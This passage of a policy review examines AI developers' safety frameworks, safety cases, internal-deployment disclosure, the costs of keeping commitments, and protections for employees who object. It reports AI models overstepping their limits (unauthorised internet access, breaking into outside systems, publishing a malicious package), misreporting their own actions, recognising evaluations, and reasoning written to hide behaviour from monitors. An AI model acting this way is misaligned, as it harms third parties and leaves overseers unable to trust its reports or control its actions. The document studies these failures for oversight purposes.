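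### Safety cases for training

OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases in training on 28 September, during the halt. Aviation and nuclear engineers already use safety cases, usually to argue that a system is safe enough to operate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also tie them to the decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested they could also inform decisions about internal deployment. OpenAI's proposal would apply them earlier, during training.

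A safety case for a training run might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it before it harmed anyone. Each claim would need evidence, such as the results of red-teaming the sandbox. If OpenAI had written such a case for its research models in the spring, the unauthorised internet access in late May would have disproved the first claim. That would have helped only if the team that saw the access had known about the safety case and someone had been required to stop work until the models could no longer reach the internet.

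OpenAI's guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, start with training. Developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and should penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of this awareness that would block further progress. The guidelines advise against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to automated graders, because the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well but hides what it is doing from monitors.

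Under other guidelines, developers should red-team every service that a model could access during training, which would have included the software service in the July incident. They should store transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and urgent alerts should pause a run automatically.

The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each more capable model may behave in new ways.

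### Three stages and the reviews between them

OpenAI relies on different protections in each of the three stages it set out in November. In the research stage, it does not yet count on the model to behave well, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use a model for practical work, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on controls that check or block its actions.

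The safety review between stages adds a separate check before internal deployment, whereas the 2025 framework concentrated on release. This check would have been useful for the long-task model, which employees were already using when OpenAI discovered how it behaved.

The review before internal deployment would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the prototype was still in what OpenAI now calls the research stage. A model that stays in that stage does not get this review, so the rules on isolation, monitoring and safety cases are the important ones for it. OpenAI also evaluates whether the protections within each stage are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

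### Anthropic, Google and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had found its models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations. The evaluations had been set up incorrectly, and the earliest dated from April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

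In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. So both companies stopped some work on unreleased models that summer, although neither was responding to a failed launch review.

Anthropic's scaling policy covers development as well as deployment, and its 2025 version provided for something close to a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them. This case can cover use by staff, because a misaligned model with access to the company's code is dangerous even before customers have it.

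In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. Meta's February 2025 framework limits access to a core research team when a model reaches its high risk level. At the critical level, Meta stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts.

Google's review addresses what a model might do when many employees rely on it for research, while Meta's limits reduce the chance that an insider will misuse a model. Neither is aimed at a model that escapes while authorised staff are testing it. DT Next reports that both companies have since disclosed incidents in which their models left test environments and attacked other systems.

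### Should companies disclose internal use?

California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit summaries every quarter. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to build or evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that neither specifies which facts about internal use a company must give.

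The proposed disclosures cover a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and the rules for employees. A company would report, for example, how long its models work without a person steering them and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. It would also explain how it has tested its safeguards, which uses it prohibits and roughly how many employees have access.

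With these facts, outsiders could estimate how much damage an internal accident might do and compare a company's later claims with what it had reported before. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders can find faults that staff have missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. His result is good evidence for giving a trusted outsider access, though it does not show that publishing the same information would make anyone safer.

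Companies have commercial and security reasons for secrecy. A report on an internal model could reveal a new training run long before release, or show competitors how a company divides its computing power. If it showed a sudden increase in internal use, competitors might speed up their own work. A detailed description of the safeguards could also help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them.

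Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish only summaries, some after a delay, and give sensitive details to regulators or to outside assessors bound by confidentiality. To limit the work involved, companies could report test scores every 90 days or after each major internal update, whichever comes first. A company could still be embarrassed if regulators disliked what they learned, but that is a weak reason for secrecy, since the risk of embarrassment would help make companies more careful.

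The security objection is stronger, but it applies more to how a safeguard works than to where a company uses it. OpenAI could have disclosed that it did not monitor its cybersecurity evaluations and still kept the workings of its monitors secret. But it would have had to be asked about those evaluations specifically, because before July it could truthfully have reported that it monitored many training runs and most internal coding, and a reader might have assumed that it monitored the evaluations too.

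The definition of internal deployment matters for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues apply the term to models that do sensitive work for the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. The prototype in the July incident was being tested, so a company could argue that it did not have to report on the prototype. To close that gap, a disclosure rule would have to cover models in training and testing as well as those that staff use in their work.

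## Do the rules hold when keeping them is costly?

However many models a safety rule covers, it constrains a company only if it changes what the company decides. Suppose a rule leads a developer to hold back a release for a month to finish testing the safeguards. The rule made a difference if the product was otherwise ready and customers were waiting, but its effect is doubtful if engineers needed that month to fix other faults anyway, because it then caused no extra delay.

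### Why outsiders rarely see the difference

To apply this test, outsiders would have to know what the company would have done without its rules. They can see a release date, but not the launch plans, revenue forecasts or arguments behind it. Even insiders may be unsure, since executives seldom write down what they would have decided under different rules.

Outsiders are also more likely to hear about restraint than about waivers. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons has good reason to announce it, because this makes the company look responsible and its technology look powerful. Companies don't announce that staff shortened a test to meet a deadline or interpreted a threshold generously. Suppose a company faces ten decisions in which keeping its rules would hurt its business, and it keeps them in five and waives them in five. If it announces four of the five acts of restraint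 and only one waiver leaks, the company will appear to outsiders to keep its rules 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

Some distortions make the rules look weaker than they are. Employees who think a review was rushed are more likely to call a reporter than those who think it went well. A team can also drop an idea because it expects the reviewers to reject it, in which case the rule has worked but left no trace. The known cases show that companies sometimes hold back and sometimes cut corners, but not how often they do either.

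### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to a BBC report carried by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, the model was so good at finding dormant software bugs that attackers could have used it to find flaws before anyone had repaired them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could look for such flaws in their own systems. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

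Anthropic gave up general sales of a leading model, which looks costly. Outsiders cannot rule out other motives, such as the expense of running a large model for millions of users, but the company cited a specific danger as its reason.

It is less clear that a written rule made Anthropic do this. Williams and Freund compared version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy with its predecessor and found that Anthropic had removed the references to cyber operations, which the older policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. The thresholds in version 3.0, from February 2026, therefore do not seem to have required Anthropic to withhold a model for its hacking ability two months later. The case is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will hold back a model, but much weaker evidence that the policy makes them do it.

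The restraint was also temporary, since Anthropic released a version of the model to the public several months later. The delay may still have prevented attacks by giving defenders time to repair their systems.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

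In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that a model that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but one that never stops may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to what Jain called "laziness", so OpenAI was withholding an improvement that customers would have noticed.

The safety explanation is plausible. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that went beyond their tasks, and an agent that also misreports its actions is especially hard to supervise. The announcement came at a bad time for OpenAI, one day before DevDay, its annual conference for software developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to call the decision a publicity stunt, but pointed out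 that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems and that OpenAI would have known this.

Sam Altman made the decision sound more routine. According to thezvi, he told CNBC that it was part of the "normal course" of business and that OpenAI was not shipping the model because it would not have been good for users. Both explanations can be true, because a model that misleads people about its work is both unsafe and a bad product. But if OpenAI would have rejected the model on quality alone, its safety rules did not change the outcome.

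OpenAI also gave up fairly little by skipping the update. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI kept most of its investment because it still had the underlying base model, which it hoped to train further for later versions. Its main loss was an early chance to respond to Anthropic, which had just released Claude Opus 5.5.

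OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved the earlier model. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

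That fault resembles one of the reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, although omitting an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes its similar scores less reassuring. Jain had said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Without a published score for that bar, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it or whether OpenAI accepted a fault that it had rejected in September.

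OpenAI canceled a planned launch after seeing test results, so its internal review had some influence. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would follow its rules when doing so is costly, because it had a recent flagship to sell and could expect to replace the shelved model within weeks.

### Unreleased models in November 2026

Both companies may soon face a more expensive choice. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in *Scoop* on 24 November that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of the Axios story, the models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, but have become harder to control in internal tests. The options under discussion include keeping future models inside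 the laboratories and no longer training more advanced ones.

Neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed one stage of training to strengthen safety. The day before the report appeared, OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT.

Anthropic told Axios that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Some employees feared that leaders would put profit first. The company now answers to public shareholders, and its shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading on the day of the report. A decision to hold back at a cost would be evidence that the rules hold, but Anthropic's statement is only a promise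 to make one.

### Less time for tests

Launch dates can put pressure on testing. OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 release date for GPT-4o. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

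OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said the tests had been sufficient but the schedule was too tight. The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's August 2024 system card rated the model "medium" for persuasion, a level that allowed release under the framework at the time.

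The order of events is more informative than the rating, because OpenAI set the launch date first and fitted the tests into the time left. To act on a worrying result, OpenAI would have had to reverse a launch decision that it was already preparing to celebrate. It could still claim to have followed its rules, because the 2023 framework set no minimum time for testing.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with the model o3 before its planned release, whereas OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of safety systems, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

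Automation can shorten testing without making it worse. A computer can take one night to run a fixed set of questions that people once needed weeks to ask and grade. It is less able to shorten the time people need to discover dangers they had not thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into the tests. If that is typical, a week of testing would miss such problems, however many automated questions staff ran.

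A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework, which calls for automated evaluations that can keep up with more frequent releases. The revision made faster testing part of the official method but still set no minimum testing period. Because OpenAI had no time limit to break, critics have had to argue about whether the testing was adequate, which outsiders are poorly placed to judge.

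### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the model card, Google's name for a system card, until 16 April. The public therefore had access to the model for 22 days before Google published an account of its safety tests.

Google said that the March version was an experimental release and that it had already tested the model for safety. It planned to publish the card when the model became generally available, and it published the card before then. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

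The disagreement depends on what counts as a release. Calling a model "experimental" changes little for its users, who face the same risks on the first day as after a formal launch. If a company can postpone its report by choosing a different label, its promise to publish barely constrains it. The delay is not evidence that Google skipped any tests, but it prevented outsiders from checking them when the information would have been most useful.

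The missing model card was easy to notice because Google had made its promise publicly. Outsiders can also allege a breach when a company publishes both its rule and its test results, as they did over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. They usually learn of a shortened test only if an employee discloses it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a costly rule by rewriting it. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If the measures were not ready, the company would have to pause.

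Anthropic believes that the old policy changed its behaviour. To meet the AI Safety Level 3 standard, it developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the standard in May 2025, although it was not certain that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic is assessing itself here, but its claim is credible because classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests. A company with no rule might have waited for clearer proof of danger.

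The same episode shows how a company can make a rule easier to keep. About a week before it activated the standard, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process a model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the change at the time. The earlier requirement may have been unrealistic, but because of the timing, Anthropic never had to meet it.

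The pause promise also had an exception from the start. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. The exception in the second version was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had reached or was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic also made the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund call this exception an "escape clause" and note that it was in a footnote, which may explain why many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

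Version 3.0 replaced the promise with two lists. One contains measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Previously, Anthropic started with strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with less strict safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

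Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected, because quick tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low and slower studies could not prove that it was high. Governments had moved slowly. One company might not be able to carry out some of the strictest measures alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

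### Can one company's pause lower the risk?

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while competitors continued, less careful developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be no safer, or even in more danger.

The argument is strongest for misuse. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with an attack, and 80 of them would switch to an equally capable rival model if Anthropic withheld its own. A pause would stop only the other 20, and Anthropic would bear the full loss from pausing.

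The argument that one company's pause achieves little if its rivals continue is weaker for accidents. Suppose two companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 2%. If one company stops and the other carries on as before, the chance falls to 1%. The other company might speed up after gaining its rival's customers, which would raise the risk again, or the pause might alarm governments into acting, which would lower it. The effect of a pause therefore depends on how others respond, and a company that wants to continue has a strong incentive to assume that their responses would cancel the benefit.

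Critics object that a company isn't bound by a rule it can drop whenever a competitor is close behind. Pausing hurts a company mainly because it has competitors, so a company that promises strict safeguards only when it has a clear lead is promising them for when a delay would hurt it least. Every developer can also consider itself more responsible than its rivals, so all of them could use that belief to justify continuing.

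Williams and Freund share some of these concerns. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Anthropic would cause less alarm by admitting high risk in a Risk Report while defending the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. And if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, they argue, it should push harder for regulation.

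The two researchers nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought that using the exception would have tempted it to understate the danger of its models. An honest statement of what the company will do seemed better to them than a promise it would not keep. Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at similar cost. But the researchers thought it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

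I'd expect the old promise to have had some value even if Anthropic would never have paused.

Employees who wanted more time for safeguards could point to the promise in the old policy, and executives who wanted to proceed had to explain why it did not apply. Under the new policy, executives have to explain the risk in a report, but they no longer have to justify setting a promise aside.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

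OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risk has changed.

OpenAI must also announce any such change. This condition is the most useful to outsiders, who might not otherwise learn of the change. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is less useful. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless rival released a similar model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet this requirement. OpenAI would also have to judge that its change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but that is easier to argue once a dangerous model is already on the market. The least careful developer could therefore lower the standard for the others.

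In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind similarly warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause may change, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was revising its framework, as Constantin reported.

Shared standards would make such exceptions less necessary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top model in response until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. He advised against announcing the delay because of legal concerns about agreements between competitors. An unannounced delay could reduce the pressure on both companies, but outsiders couldn't tell it from an ordinary gap between releases.

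### Studies of kept commitments

Individual cases are weak evidence of companies' general record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the US government had obtained from them in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

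The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had joined a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. The results varied widely between indicators:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
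| Red-team all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model has to describe its abilities anyway, so a perfect score for doing so does not show that the commitment had any effect. Fewer companies met the indicators that offered less commercial benefit. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for that commitment and its results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the 17% figure.

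The study used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. A company that had good security but did not disclose it would score zero, so a low score may reflect secrecy. The method could also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations. Eight months after the study's cut-off date, Reuters revealed the internal standards that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

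Yes-or-no scores also don't show how well a company did something. OpenAI received every point for red-teaming in a study that covered 2024, the year it reportedly squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week. It did not receive the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which Google and Inflection received partly because they had built safety assessments into their pre-launch checks.

In an earlier survey, published in July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, which mark content as AI-generated, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues reached largely similar conclusions with a more detailed method.

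The promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 is easier to check, because they agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted only twelve frameworks from the twenty signatories, although a company can meet this commitment just by publishing a document.

These figures don't show what the companies would have done without their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% in the White House study, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but the members may have been more active on safety before they promised anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did and saying whether the commitment changed their behaviour. A company could still exaggerate the effect, but it would have to name a decision that outsiders could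 investigate.

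## Do the rules restrain or protect individual employees?

Studies of whether AI developers keep their commitments score whole companies, but individual employees carry out the rules. The same rules can restrain employees by limiting what they may ship, test, use or publish, or protect them when they disagree with a manager. For example, a tester who wants another week can cite a written requirement, and the manager who wants to launch has to answer it.

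Under OpenAI's rule, staff should pause work after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that it is false. This both restrains and protects employees. An engineer on call can no longer let a valuable training run continue on a hunch that the alert is false. But an engineer who stops the run over a false alarm can defend the decision more easily by pointing to the rule than by pointing to personal judgement.

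### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

In 2020 Google began an extra review of research on certain subjects, Reuters reported that December, based on internal documents and interviews with staff. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on topics such as analyzing faces and emotions, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included the oil industry, China, self-driving cars and systems that recommend content, which are central to YouTube.

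A senior manager who reviewed a paper on recommendation systems told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they did not have to hide real problems. The authors then removed all references to Google's products.

A company has fair reasons to check what its researchers publish, and Google's ordinary review already looked for trade secrets. The new review differed because a paper's subject could trigger it even if nobody had found a mistake, and because it involved people whose job was to protect Google's reputation. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, warned that blocking sound research for such reasons would amount to censorship.

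That month Google also parted with Timnit Gebru, the team's other leader. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) calls this perhaps the best-known firing in the field. Gebru was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of ever larger language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru maintains that Google fired her.

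Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the authors had not given reviewers the required two weeks and had overlooked relevant work. Colleagues objected that Google did not enforce the deadline consistently. If they were right, managers could use the deadline to act against one researcher, while other researchers could not rely on it as a standard. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review, so her case is better evidence about Google's control of publication in general than about that rule.

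### What objectors risk when no rule backs them

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on the fairness and accountability of AI products for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), before AI companies wrote their frontier safety frameworks. Eleven did this work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. Some volunteers investigated possible bias in models before launch, sometimes at risk to their careers, and they often got no credit for it in performance reviews.

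*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found similar problems in 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Their coworkers were generally friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted advice that would delay a launch. One interviewee, whom the paper calls Sam, said that calling loudly for more caution was risky because it "was not built into the process". Another, Dave, who had started his company's work on AI ethics, left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem around the time of a launch, and he saw no protections if he had to blow the whistle.

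These employees had no formal authority, so they depended on personal relationships, which a reorganisation could suddenly end. One intern had three bosses in three months. Microsoft later broke up a central AI ethics team and laid off staff, saying it had moved individual workers into product teams. Such a move can bring ethics specialists closer to the product, but they then work for the managers whose launches they may need to question.

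*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) studied software engineers more broadly, through 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. One interviewee refused to work on a rushed hospital update that he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered the update. Another interviewee proposed a fix for software that could have wrongly denied people insurance. The client dismissed his concern, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

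Some respondents said that having savings or no dependants made it easier to risk objecting. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs may have to leave the United States if they don't find another employer quickly.

A newer survey suggests that most developers would carry out at least some troubling requests. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a study by the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo of 421 developers surveyed in 2024. About 74% said they would build a feature that restricts "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool that monitors citizens. More than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The question about freedoms was hypothetical, and some respondents may have thought such a tool justified, so not all of the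 74% would necessarily act against their conscience.

The interviews strongly suggest that objectors often bear the risk personally, but they cannot show how often. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had an ethical concern. None of these studies compared similar objectors with and without a written rule to support them. Most participants worked on problems such as bias, privacy or military use, so an employee who objects to a possible biological weapons risk at an AI company today might be treated differently.

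### When a written rule helps

A general statement of values gives an objector little protection. Widder and colleagues interviewed a man who had quoted his organisation's code of ethics when arguing that the organisation should fix or stop a job-matching application that did not vet employers properly. A director told him that his contract meant he could not be dismissed, but that his career in the aid sector was more or less over.

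A specific right to refuse is more useful. Another respondent's company had a policy that let employees refuse to work on software for military use without proving that a particular project was wrong. Such a rule protects the employee's conscience but doesn't change what the company builds, because a manager can give the work to someone else.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a process closer to today's frameworks, in which product teams had to assess a product's impact at the start of development and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". The interviewees mostly liked this process. Elsewhere, engineers given a tool for measuring fairness asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no clear answer.

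A frontier safety framework gives testers at least some protection. If a model passes an indicative threshold at OpenAI, a tester can point out that the Safety Advisory Group has to consider the result, without first persuading a product manager that the danger is real. The group may still recommend release, but the manager can't end the discussion by saying there is no time for it.

Anthropic has claimed benefits of this kind. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that the policy had helped to structure discussions about project timelines and staff numbers, and that about 8% of the company's employees were then working on security or related areas. This is the company's own account, and a fast-growing company with valuable secrets would have hired security staff anyway. A tester's account of a particular launch that a rule had delayed would be stronger evidence, but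 safety staff have said little publicly about such cases.

A rule can also put testers under pressure. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In its 2024 compliance review, published with its policy updates, Anthropic found that one round had finished three days late. Staff had used the extra days to get more out of the model, which improved the tests but broke the rule. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A minimum testing period would protect testers more directly, since managers could not shorten it to meet a launch date.

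OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, was less useful to the staff. In July 2023 the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had not made clear when the team would get the computing power, so the team could not easily show at any given moment that the company had broken its promise.

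The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about unmonitored tests before the attack on Hugging Face were in an even weaker position. They could argue that the tests were dangerous, but they had no obvious rule to cite because the published framework did not clearly require monitoring.

### Complaints inside the company

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Outside research partners and evaluators can apparently use the service too. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that the reporting policy covers only such breaches. Anthropic had not published its policies for handling other misconduct when AIWI wrote its analysis.

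Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in February 2026 and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is useful because a tester may not know whether a shortened evaluation breaks the policy or is just bad practice, and may be unwilling to make a formal accusation while unsure.

Reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so an employee who thinks the company should not have approved a model may have to complain to one of the people who approved it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy provided for reports about the officer's own conduct to go to board members. Anonymity also has limits, because if only four people ran a test, their manager may be able to guess which of them reported a problem with it.

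What employees can report through the channel also depends on the policy's commitments. Before February 2026, an employee could have reported a failure to pause when the required safeguards were not ready. Under the current policy, an employee could report a knowingly misleading Risk Report, but generally could not report the decision to continue as a breach just because the model seemed too dangerous.

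OpenAI lets employees report breaches of its Preparedness Framework under its Raising Concerns Policy and promises to investigate them. An earlier case shows why employees might hesitate to report breaches. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, said in June 2024 that he had received a formal warning after sending board members a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI had later fired him. The company's stated reason was that he had leaked information, and it denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but employees who heard his account might have concluded that writing to the board was risky.

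### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI also restricted what employees could say after they left. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. He told The New York Times that he had been prepared to give up about $1.7 million in equity, most of his wealth. Few employees could afford to lose that much, so the public silence of other former staff was poor evidence that they were satisfied with the company's safety work.

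Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares, though his signature does not prove that he had read the provision. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

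In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar employees from criticizing them over risks, and to allow anonymous reports to boards, regulators and independent experts. The four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names.

Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements but stopped in 2024. In its October 2024 policy, the company promised not to use these clauses to prevent people from raising safety concerns publicly. This removes one penalty for speaking out, but employees still have confidentiality duties, which may stop them from giving the details that would make a warning convincing.

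### What the law protects

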